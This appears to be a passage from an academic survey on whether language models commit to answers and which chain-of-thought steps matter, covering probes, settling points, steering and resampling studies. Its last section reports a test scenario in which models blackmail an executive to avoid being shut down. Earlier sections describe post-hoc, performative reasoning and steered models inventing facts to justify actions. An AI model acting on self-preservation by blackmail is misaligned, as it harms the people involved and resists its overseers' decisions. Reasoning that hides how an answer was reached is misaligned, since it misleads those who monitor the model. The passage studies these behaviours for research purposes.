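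Floridi and colleagues could accept all of Rothschild's evidence, since they agree that the outputs look like good reasoning. The disagreement is about whether a process that draws words from learned probabilities can also be an inference. Floridi and colleagues treat drawing words this way and inferring as alternatives, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account gives no reason to. If training has given a network a stable tendency to move from "17 divides 1,003" to "1,003 is not prime", and from similar premises to similar conclusions, then producing probabilities is how the network follows a rule.

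Floridi and colleagues make a better point when they distinguish thinking of a hypothesis from testing it, and argue that a model on its own does only the first. This is plausible for the mill, where testing a date would mean looking at records that the model doesn't have. But a model can test whether 17 is a factor of 1,003 by multiplying 17 by 59 in its chain of thought.

Rothschild's argument has a different limit, which is that a model can be good at inference in general and still write a chain of thought that has nothing to do with its answer on a particular occasion. The word "inference" also causes some confusion. Højer accepts that language models perform "inference" in the statistician's sense of generalising or predicting from data, but denies that they reason. Højer and Rothschild could therefore both say that a model infers and mean different things.

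### Settling a question and answering for it

Reasoning about whether 1,003 is prime normally ends when the reasoner considers the question settled. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, in *Controlling Attitudes* (2006), treats believing something as having settled the question of whether it is true. A believer is therefore answerable for the belief, so others can fairly ask for reasons and criticise them. Only considerations that bear on the question can settle it. A prize for believing that 1,003 is prime might make you want to believe it, but it has no bearing on whether the number is prime.

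The sampler's random number has no bearing on the correct answer, whether the model is looking for a factor or dating the mill. In the branch that tries 17, the random number only led the model to the factor, and the factor settles the question. A model that dates the mill gives an answer without settling the question, like a quiz contestant who has to guess before time runs out.

Robert Brandom's account of commitment concerns public practice more than the state of someone's mind. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* summarises it and applies it to a chatbot. For Brandom, when you assert something, you take on a *commitment*, a status that others can hold you to. Whether you also have *entitlement* to the claim depends on whether you can defend it. You are also committed to consequences you haven't noticed, and these depend on your other claims. If you say that a berry is red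 and that it is a raspberry, you are committed to its being ripe, but if you say that the red berry is a blackberry, you are committed to its being unripe. When two of your commitments conflict, you have to defend one of them or withdraw something.

By this standard, a model that tells a user that 1,003 is prime is committed to the claim that 17 does not divide it. Once the user points out that 17 × 59 = 1,003, the model loses its entitlement to its answer and should take it back. The regenerate button has no counterpart in this practice, since people cannot completely unsay things. It removes the assertion from the conversation without anyone withdrawing it, and the new reply does not acknowledge the earlier one. A contradictory answer in a separate run breaks a commitment only if the same speaker is answerable for both runs.

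In November 2025, Muhammad tested how Claude Sonnet handled conflicting commitments. When asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, the model opposed a ban, partly on the grounds that such companions can provide "genuine comfort". Muhammad then told it to assume that long-term studies had found more social withdrawal and worse mental health among users. The model acknowledged the conflict and said that severe, widespread harm would strengthen the case for a ban, but it never withdrew the claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that the model was better at describing how a view should be revised than at revising its own.

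This is only one conversation, and another run might have included a plain retraction. The studies were imaginary, so the model could reasonably say what would follow if they were real. Muhammad anticipates this reply and objects that so much hedging leaves it unclear what the model is committed to. That seems a fair complaint about the conversation, but human policy advisers often talk the same way.

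Chains of thought raise a further difficulty because they often contain claims that the model soon abandons. A model might write "1,003 looks prime", divide it by 17, and then answer that it isn't prime. Julia Staffel's *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* (2023) distinguishes *transitional attitudes*, which people form on the way to a conclusion, from the *terminal attitudes* they hold once they conclude. A detective halfway through the evidence may think that the butler probably did it without having reached a verdict. If the rest of the evidence points to the cook, the detective can conclude that the cook did it without reversing an earlier conclusion.

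"1,003 looks prime" is like the detective's early suspicion, so abandoning it breaks no commitment. If the model said in its final answer that 1,003 is prime and then used 17 as a factor of it in the next sentence, it would have to resolve the contradiction. The end of the chain of thought is a convenient point to treat as the start of commitment, but it may be the wrong one. A model's preferred answer may stop changing long before then, and the next section describes how researchers measure this. But an answer that has stopped changing is not necessarily one the model would defend.

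### Whether sampling can be choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't have commitments of any kind. The argument is about moral responsibility, but it depends on a view of what commitment requires:

1. Only an agent that can have commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To have commitments, an agent needs states that are meaningful to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
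3. This kind of agency is the free will that moral responsibility requires.
4. Language models have no states that are meaningful to them and can't regard their outputs as their own.
5. So language models are not morally responsible for what they produce.

Keshet supports the first premise by comparing someone who deliberately deceives a friend with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver has committed to a course of action and can be asked to answer for it. Keshet supports the second premise by contrasting a person with a thermometer. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there isn't one, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. A person who makes a promise can also later recognise it as their own and see whether they have kept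 it.

In the third premise, free will means acting for reasons and owning what one does. Keshet says explicitly that free will doesn't require actions to be undetermined.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Keshet argues that a model learns statistical patterns among words without grasping what they mean, and calculates its outputs without endorsing them. Sampling varies the outputs by random draw, which isn't a decision, though it may look like choosing between alternatives. Systems that write several chains of thought and pick the most common answer don't make a decision either, because they select the answer by counting, without recognising anything as a reason for it.

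Keshet is right that a random draw isn't a choice, so randomness can't turn a model into an agent. But it doesn't follow that randomness prevents a model from being one. Turning the randomness off wouldn't give a model commitments or beliefs either. On Keshet's own account, free will depends on whether the system responds to reasons and owns its actions.

A process can involve chance and still respond to reasons. Suppose the question had been about 1,009 instead of 1,003. A model that tries 17 would find that it leaves a remainder, carry on to 31 and correctly answer that 1,009 is prime. Its answers to the two questions differ because 1,003 is divisible by 17 and 1,009 is prime. A model that stops at 13 would call both numbers prime, so its answer doesn't depend on whether the number is prime. Chance determines whether the model stops at 13 or tries 17, but if it tries 17, its answer responds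 to the relevant reason. Likewise, a student who tries 17 because a number 17 bus happens to go past has still proved that 1,003 isn't prime.

Keshet could reply that responsiveness belongs to the model as a whole, not to its best branch. The model in the example responds to the factor 17 in only 70% of its runs, which is less control than we expect from a responsible agent. This is a good objection to that model, but it depends on how often the model goes wrong, so it has less force against a model that finds the factor in 99% of runs.

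Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. Keshet says that developers don't use sampling during training, which is true when a model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, however, the model samples whole chains of thought, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Højer mentions this kind of training but doesn't take it as evidence of real reasoning. Reinforcement learning makes a model's probabilities depend partly on whether an answer is correct, as well as on how often people have written it.

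The remaining claims, about meaning and ownership, don't depend on sampling. The claim about meaning is part of a general dispute about whether a computer's states can mean anything to it. Even if Goldstein and Levinstein are right that models represent the world, Keshet would say that representing it isn't enough. The claim about ownership is easier to test.

### Words put in a model's mouth

Text that someone else inserts into a model's reply is *off-policy* if the model would not plausibly have produced it from that prefix. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used such text to test whether Anthropic's Claude models could tell their own words from inserted ones.

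Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked it to say the first word that came to mind, but filled in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the reply was intentional or an accident. Models typically said it was an accident. They could have based this answer on the text of the conversation, where "bread" was an unlikely reply, or on their earlier activations, which might carry information about the word they would otherwise have produced.

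To find out, Lindsey altered the model's activations in an experiment with 50 random pairings of a sentence and a word. When Lindsey added a pattern representing the inserted word while the model processed the sentence, before the word appeared, Claude Opus 4.1 became less likely to disown the word. Sometimes the model said that it had meant to say it and made up an explanation. Lindsey also tried adding a pattern for some other random word, to check that the effect didn't come merely from disturbing the network. Adding the matching pattern only after the inserted word had appeared did not have a similar effect.

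Claude Opus 4.1's answer therefore depended partly on what the network had represented before the word appeared, not only on the text. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in many other Claude models. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable. In a separate test, these two models had to notice and name a concept that Lindsey had added to their activations, and they succeeded only about 20% of the time even under the best conditions.

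These results count against Keshet's claim that models have no standpoint from which to disown an output. But they show only a weak form of ownership, since a model can recognise a word as one it was about to say without endorsing it. When Lindsey tricked a model into claiming "bread" as its own, the model defended a word it had never chosen. This mistake shows that a model's saying "I meant that" is weak evidence that it did. It doesn't show that models never own their words, because people also invent reasons for what they have done, as Smithies notes.

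The test also can't distinguish the two branches about 1,003, because the model might well have written either "Next" or "So". If the model later compared "So" with its earlier activations, it would probably find no mismatch. To disown that step for the right reason, it would have to notice that stopping at 13 was too early.

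## When a model settles on an answer

A model can write hundreds of words of reasoning before it states an answer, but its preferred answer may stop changing long before the end. The *settling point* is the position in a run after which the preferred answer no longer changes. Many researchers who measure it call it "commitment", though not in Hieronymi's or Brandom's sense, which involves answering for a claim. If a model settles before it starts to reason, the text that follows is probably not how it reached the answer, whereas the text may have helped produce the answer if the model settles only at the last step.

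### Measuring the settling point

At temperature zero, cutting a run partway and letting the model continue can't show whether it had already settled on its answer, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026). A model that always takes the top-ranked token will write the same remaining text again from any point in its original output. The original answer would return even if the cut came after the first word and the model's preference was about to change several times.

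Zhang and colleagues instead calculate, at each position, how probable the model makes two continuations, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". The score S of a continuation is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, and the difference between the scores is

δ = S(yes) − S(no)

If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, δ is the log-odds of "yes". A δ of 0 favours neither answer. A δ of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, or an 88% probability of "yes", and a δ of −2 means an 88% probability of "no". The settling point is the first position where δ is at least 2 in size, favours the model's final answer, and keeps favouring it until the model answers. The *lead* is the number of tokens from the settling point to the answer.

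Suppose a model answers "yes" at the 50th token, and δ takes these invented values along the way:

| Token | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | −2.6 | 2.3 | −0.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Judging by these positions alone, the model settles at token 35, with a lead of 15. It doesn't settle at token 15, because "no" is ahead again at token 25. The fall to 1.6 doesn't matter, because "yes" is still ahead. In the village mill example, where "no" has a probability of 70% until the model answers, δ stays at about −0.85. The model favours "no" throughout but never settles by this standard, and the sampler still draws "yes" in 30% of runs.

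The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, at temperature zero. The model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, filling in a five-line template that ended with a verdict. Other versions changed the template's wording or the answer words, or asked which of two sums was larger. The model settled on its answer an average of 17 to 31 tokens before giving it, and the answer appeared after 37 to 54 tokens. When comparing sums, the model typically settled within the first few tokens, sometimes on a wrong answer. In eight runs it settled on a wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before giving it, so δ tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

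Part of the lead on the even-or-odd question probably comes from the template. Its fourth line states whether the total is even or odd, and the fifth gives the verdict. A reader can infer the verdict "yes" once the model has written "even", but Zhang and colleagues count the answer as visible only when the verdict appears. In a stricter replication, the average lead fell to 3.5 to 4.7 tokens on the even-or-odd versions and to 13.7 on the comparison of sums. Three or four tokens is roughly the distance from the word "even" to the verdict in the original template.

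Researchers can also identify a settling point only in hindsight. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that stopped a run once the magnitude of δ had reached 2 and the same answer had led at three positions in a row. On the even-or-odd versions, the answer favoured at the stopping point matched the final one only 51% to 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The favoured answer changed between two and seven times per run, on average. Rules that the researchers tuned on other runs matched the final answer about 90% to 100% of the time.

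The answer a model would give now can also differ from the one its run will reach. In the example of 1,003, every run in which the sampler has drawn "Next" goes on to find the factor 17 and answer "no". But if the model had to answer at that moment, after six failed divisions and before trying 17, it might well say that 1,003 is prime. δ would then favour the wrong answer even though the run was certain to end with "no".

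### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

Several teams have looked for the answer in a model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. These activations are the same in every run of a question, so a probe at that position predicts the same answer each time. If that prediction almost always matches the final answer, the sampled reasoning must rarely change the answer.

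In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained such probes on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of two-choice question at a temperature of 0.7. Each probe was scored by its *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a random question the model will answer "yes" above a random question the model will answer "no". Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The probes scored about 0.99 or higher when the model had to spot anachronisms in statements about history or judge whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. They scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most, so the answers there could depend much more on the reasoning.

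In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, that had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a search function, or reply without one. Probes predicted this choice before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both sets of requests and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The AUC fell soon after the reasoning began and was close to 1 by the end. The predictions from before the reasoning matched those from the end more than 80% of the time, so in up to a fifth of cases either the decision changed or the first prediction was wrong.

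A probe might succeed here without detecting a decision. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, anyone who reads the request can guess that a competent model won't use it. The activations could represent the mismatch between the request and the tool before the model has decided what to do.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, controlled for this by comparing their probe with a classifier given only the prompt's text. The model, Qwen3-8B, read a conversation among several people and decided whether to speak up, for instance to correct a mistake, or stay silent. Before the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.664 and the text classifier's was 0.631, a difference well within the margin of error. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976. Most of the rise came near the end of the reasoning, so this model seems to have decided while reasoning.

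The same method did find an early decision in a version of the model that Mendi and Bent had trained to answer without reasoning. There the probe scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt, against 0.621 for the text alone. This makes it less likely that the method missed an early decision in the reasoning model. Before the reasoning began, the reasoning model's activations did contain information about the kind of help the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition. The model may have recognised a gap in the discussion first and worked out later whether to mention it.

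### Easy and hard questions

Models seem to settle earlier on questions they can answer from memory. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science problems that take several steps. The researchers used two methods to predict the final answer from many points in each chain of thought. One was a probe, and the other was a *forced answer*, in which they cut the chain short and made the model choose immediately. Another language model, the monitor, read the text up to each point and reported which answer, if any, the text had indicated.

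On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On the science questions, DeepSeek-R1's probe, forced answers and monitor all started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarised this as the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a noticeable gap remained even on the hard science questions.

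Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probability the probe assigned to the final answer was above 90% throughout.

The monitor's lag is weaker evidence than it may seem that the model's reasoning was a performance. The monitor was told to report an answer only if the text had indicated one, so it would also lag behind a student who knew the answer but wrote out the case for each option before choosing. The lag does show that the text didn't reveal how far the model had got towards an answer, which matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its chain of thought.

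Whether a question is easy depends on the model, since one model may have to work out a fact that another has stored. Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On the recall questions, the probe for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, began near chance accuracy and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning.

Some tasks seem to require the written steps. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested models on twelve tasks, including one in which the model must determine whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The prompt contains the whole sequence, so a model that could count the digits without writing out steps would know the answer immediately. But the models did little better than guess without a chain of thought. When they used one, they counted digit by digit, and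 a probe's probability for the right answer stayed near 50% until the final count, when it passed 90%. Xu and colleagues found early signs of the answer on easier tasks, but they interpret these as a rough impression rather than a plan of the upcoming reasoning.

### A sudden change partway through

A model can answer some questions at once and others only at the last step of its reasoning, but on many it settles on an answer partway through. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for this point in three reasoning models working on mathematics, logic and science problems. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence, made the model answer and recorded its confidence. They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence that raised confidence most.

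In the gpt-oss-20b model's runs on competition mathematics, a single sentence often seems to have taken the model most of the way from no answer to its final one. The largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and confidence was usually close either to its level without any reasoning or to its level at the end. The size of the largest rise is better evidence of a sudden change than its existence, since every run has one.

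The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4, a Google model, reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the set of problems, while gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues excluded problems the model could already solve without reasoning, so even the early boundaries don't simply reflect recall. They also kept only runs in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by at least 50 percentage points, which guarantees a large overall rise but not a sudden one.

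Before the boundary, the models often favoured one answer with some confidence and then dropped it. Runs of gpt-oss-20b with at least one such guess were more than twice as long as runs without one. When the researchers compared two runs on the same mathematics problem, typically 71% of the guesses that occurred in either run occurred in both. Although the wording varies with the random draws, the guesses seem to depend more on the problem and the model's weights.

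After the boundary, the models kept hedging and rechecking, but their confidence in the final answer stayed high. Changing numbers in this later text affected the answer much less often than changing numbers before the boundary. Scalena and colleagues call the later text *epiphenomenal*, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

That word is too strong for at least some of the text. Suppose a model finds that 17 × 59 = 1,003, settles on "not prime" and then multiplies the two numbers again to check. The check leaves the answer unchanged because the multiplication was right, but it was still worth doing because it might have changed the answer if the multiplication had been wrong. Scalena and colleagues caution that the later text may have uses their method doesn't measure. They also point out that forcing an answer is an intervention, since the model might otherwise have kept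 deliberating.

### What a probe may be reading

A chain of thought that weighs several options has to name them. Just before a name appears, the activations must contain the information needed to write it, so a probe that seems to detect the model's decision may only detect the next name the model will mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using artificial logic puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained two probes at the token just before the text first named a wrong candidate, in runs that hadn't yet named the right one. One was trained to predict the next candidate mentioned and the other to predict the final answer.

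For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next mention was right 97% of the time and the probe for the final answer 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with 87% and 24%. In a further test, the final-answer probe was no better than chance sixteen tokens before the concluding text named the answer. It was right 39% of the time at four tokens before and 86% at one token before, so someone who looked only at that last position could easily mistake a word about to be written for a decision.

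In an exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The swap changed which candidate the model named next in 70% of cases, but changed its final answer in only 0.5%. On these puzzles, at least, a model can be about to name a candidate without being more likely to give it as its final answer.

The pattern reversed on multiple-choice questions like those in *Reasoning Theater*. With Qwen3-8B, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option mentioned beat its own by only 23. Before the reasoning had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe still beat its baseline by 40 points. When the model went on to answer wrongly, the probe usually predicted that wrong answer, so it wasn't just detecting the correct one. Han and colleagues could not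 tell whether the model, the task or the type of probe caused the reversal, and they don't regard their results as refuting Boppana and colleagues or Scalena and colleagues.

The criticism applies most strongly to probes at positions where the text is about to name an option. It applies less to a probe at the end of the prompt, since the first words of a chain of thought seldom give the answer, and less to Scalena and colleagues' boundary, which they located by making the model answer. Mendi and Bent raise a related worry about probes at the end of the reasoning. If the last sentence is "so I should speak", a probe can score well just by detecting that sentence. This could partly explain the jump to 0.976 in their study, in which case the decision may have formed somewhat before a probe could easily detect it.

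### Knowledge, rationalisation or a leaning

If a probe correctly predicts a model's answer before the reasoning begins, the model may already have had the answer. It may have been set to argue for that answer whatever the reasoning turned up. Or it may have leaned toward the answer but could still have changed it given good reasons.

Knowledge is the natural explanation when a model settles on the right answer to an easy question. Someone who remembers that 1,003 is 17 × 59 can still write out the trial division for a reader. The division is a sound reason for the answer, and presenting it as an explanation is honest. It would be misleading only if they presented it as how they found the answer. If the probe was right, DeepSeek-R1's remark that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant comes close to misleading readers in this way.

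In rationalisation, the answer shapes the reasons. The clearest examples come from *steering*, in which researchers add a pattern to a model's activations to push it towards one answer. As their pattern, Cox and colleagues used the average difference between the activations that preceded "yes" and those that preceded "no". When they steered a model towards calling a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi plausible, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases, the steered models stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

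Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering models towards or away from calling a tool reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the set of requests. The range was 11% to 79% at full strength with reasoning turned on. Steering with a pattern taken from an unrelated true-or-false task never reversed a decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. On one set of requests, two language models acting as judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those, they found that the model had invented facts or wishes in its reasoning to justify the call.

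These results show that models can produce reasons to fit an answer, but not how often they do so without interference. The evidence that a decision made before the reasoning controls the outcome is also weaker than it seems. Both teams kept adding the pattern while the model wrote its reasoning, so it may have worked by changing each step. Stopping before the model wrote its first word would better test whether the early state is enough to determine the answer.

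In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) studied a mistake that arises without steering. Jo told Qwen3-8B that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs under several sets of instructions, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Allowing up to 4,096 tokens of output barely helped, though nine of the ten correct answers came from runs with extended reasoning.

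In one run the model considered walking speed, weather and effort, briefly raised the possibility that the car was already near the car wash, and recommended walking without resolving the point. Jo thinks the reasoning never justified this answer. But the model could also have been reasoning sincerely about the wrong question, namely the best way for a person to travel 100 metres. A wrong answer that appears in nearly every run shows a strong tendency, which could come from how the model interprets the question rather than from a commitment to defending a conclusion.

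Jo also used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. At the start of the reply, it answered "walk" for only 6 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk", which is weak evidence that the model had settled before reasoning. The oracle was also very sensitive to wording. When its input included a recommendation to walk, it identified the recommendation in 11 of 16 cases if the question offered "walk or drive" as choices, but in only 2 of 16 if the question was open-ended.

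Jo examined six correct runs in this way, and five still read as "walk" just before the model recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it. This would be a good example of reasoning overturning a leaning, but the oracle's readings may be wrong, since it identified the recommendation to drive in only three of the six runs even when the input included it.

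Stronger evidence that reasoning can overturn a leaning comes from DeepSeek-R1's answer to a question about what a line of Python 3 code prints. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model wrote about a difference between the two versions, and the probe switched to a different answer at about the same time. In 215 of 522 runs on the recall questions, the probe's confidence began at 90% or more and never fell below that. These runs, which looked settled from the start, had fewer than half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals per step as the others. Boppana and colleagues found that such remarks did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's predictions, so the remarks may be a sign of uncertainty without resolving it.

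A model may still change an answer that a probe can predict almost perfectly. Cox and colleagues' probes were nearly perfect on the questions about anachronisms, yet replacing a model's chain of thought with a misleading one changed more than half of its correct answers, for every model tested. The probes could predict the answers early because the models' own reasoning seldom contradicted their initial leaning. Accurate early prediction therefore can't by itself show whether an answer is fixed or just went unchallenged.

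### Why settling is not commitment

Staffel's detective might suspect the butler from the first page of the file and accuse him after reading all of it. In hindsight, we could say the detective's preference settled on the first page. But the suspicion was only a transitional attitude at that point, even though it matched the final accusation.

A model that favours "yes" from token 35 onward may be in the same position. At that point it has asserted nothing, so nobody can ask it to defend the answer or take it back. It may later write "let me check this again", which at least presents the question as open. The measurement records only what happened in one run, so it doesn't show whether a failed check would have changed the model's answer.

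A model can also commit to an answer without settling on one. In the mill example, the model never settles, but once it tells a user that the mill was built after 1700, the user can fairly ask for the model's grounds and expect a retraction if a 1690 map shows a mill. By Brandom's standard, the model has taken on a commitment, though it probably has no entitlement to the claim.

Researchers find a settling point by working backward from the model's answer, but commitment mostly concerns what the model does after answering. A model that settled on a verdict long before stating it may still abandon it as soon as a user objects. For example, measuring when Claude Sonnet 5 settled on its verdict about cleaning a wound would not have predicted its reversal in Huang and Zhang's study.

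## Which steps in a chain of thought affect the answer

A settling point shows when a model's preferred answer stopped changing in one run, but not which sentence changed it. Reading the chain of thought often doesn't reveal this either. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a model working on a geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both remarks look equally useful. The researchers let the model continue many times from just before and just after each one. The first remark did not change the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer, but the second raised that chance from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to find a sign error.

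*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) develops this kind of comparison into a general method. It argues that a single chain of thought can't show what caused an answer, because the model could have written many other chains from the same prompt. The researchers therefore cut a chain just before a sentence, generate 100 continuations, and compare the answers from continuations that contain the sentence's content with those from continuations that don't. Since the text before the cut is identical, only random sampling determines what comes next, much as a coin toss determines which patients in a trial receive a drug.

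The method also fits the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence, which covers causes that only make their effects more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the definition: an event depends causally on an earlier one if its chance would have been much lower had the earlier one not occurred. Resampling estimates the chance with and without the earlier event, at least roughly.

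### Putting a number on a step

Macar and colleagues measure the importance of a sentence S as

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of answers when the model continues from S. T is the sentence the model writes when it has to replace S, and p(A′ | T ≉ S) is the distribution of answers when T differs in meaning from S. Another program judges whether two sentences differ in meaning by turning each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

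D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

In the original example of 1,003, no run that tries 17 ever answers "yes", which would make the divergence infinite. So let the model slip occasionally. With the step "try 17" it answers "no" 95% of the time and "yes" 5%, and without the step it answers "no" 20% of the time and "yes" 80%. The importance of the step is then

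0.20 × ln(0.20/0.95) + 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.05) ≈ −0.31 + 2.22 ≈ 1.9 nats

Swapping the two distributions would give about 1.3 nats, so the order matters.

Requiring T to differ from S raises the importance considerably in this example. The model tries 17 in 70% of runs anyway, so most of the replacement sentences would be "try 17" again. If these counted too, the answer would be "no" in 72.5% of the comparison runs, and the importance would fall to about 0.27 nats.

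Du and colleagues criticise both parts of this measure. A divergence of 1.9 nats doesn't show whether the step moved the model towards "no" or away from it, and shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. When a model nearly always writes the same next sentence, there are also too few different replacements for a reliable comparison. They instead use the *advantage* of a step, a quantity from reinforcement learning. It is the chance of reaching a given answer just after the step minus the chance just before it. For "try 17" and the answer "no", the advantage is 95% minus 72.5%, or 22.5 percentage points. A step that the model was almost certain to take has an advantage near zero, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

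### Earlier searches for decisive steps

Researchers first looked for single decisive tokens. In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues proposed that a few "forking tokens" can send the rest of a text towards a different outcome. Small samples make such forks look more common than they are. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) drew at least 200 continuations per branch on 100 multiple-choice questions, using two models with 8 billion parameters. Most of the apparent forks were sampling noise, but a few sharp ones remained.

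Du and colleagues also found that consequential steps are rare. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance of the model's final answer by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps in a small Qwen3 model's mathematics solutions qualified, and even fewer did when the model used extended reasoning. Other language models did poorly at identifying these steps from the text. Training them for the task helped a good deal with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones.

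Which kinds of sentence matter most depends on how researchers measure importance. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter model on ten hard mathematics problems. Calculations changed the model's answers most when it had to answer immediately after each sentence, but plans and expressions of doubt had more influence than calculations when it could continue reasoning. Both results make sense if a plan makes the later calculation almost inevitable. For example, dividing 1,003 by 17 changes what the model would answer if interrupted, but the earlier decision to try 17 had already made that division likely.

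### Ideas that come back

If a researcher deletes "try 17", the model may write "Let me double-check" and try 17 two sentences later. Suppose this happens in three quarters of the continuations that begin with a different sentence. About 76% of all these continuations will then answer "no", and the step's measured importance will be only 0.2 nats instead of 1.9. A single deletion would make the step look almost irrelevant, even though the answer depends heavily on whether the model ever tries 17.

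Macar and colleagues use the term *resilience* for an idea's tendency to return. They remove a sentence, resample, and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the removed one. If that sentence is close enough, they cut the text there and resample again. The resilience score is the number of times the idea returns before a continuation leaves it out. If the model returns to 17 twice and then finishes without it, the score is 2.

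They then recalculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears, a measure they call *counterfactual++ importance*. In the invented example, this restores the 1.9 nats. But it also makes the method less like a drug trial, because the researchers now select runs by what happens later in the text. The runs that never return to 17 may be those in which the model happened to write "that covers all the small primes". That remark could explain some of their "yes" answers, so the missing step may not account for the whole difference.

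### Blackmail and stated self-preservation

Macar and colleagues applied the method to a test scenario that Aengus Lynch and colleagues designed at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional consulting firm. The emails reveal that a new executive, Kyle, will wipe Alex at five o'clock and is hiding an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair, and their chains of thought often contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." Such a sentence appears to give the model's reason for the blackmail.

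The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. They resampled 100 times at every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or stating a wish to survive. It also classified the outcomes, which ranged from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

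Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds. Once they were gone, their measured importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, which would shift a yes-or-no outcome near 50% by two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a decision to email Kyle about the affair, were considerably more important. This difference appeared only when the researchers kept the removed ideas from returning. When they deleted a sentence just once, every kind of sentence looked about equally important.

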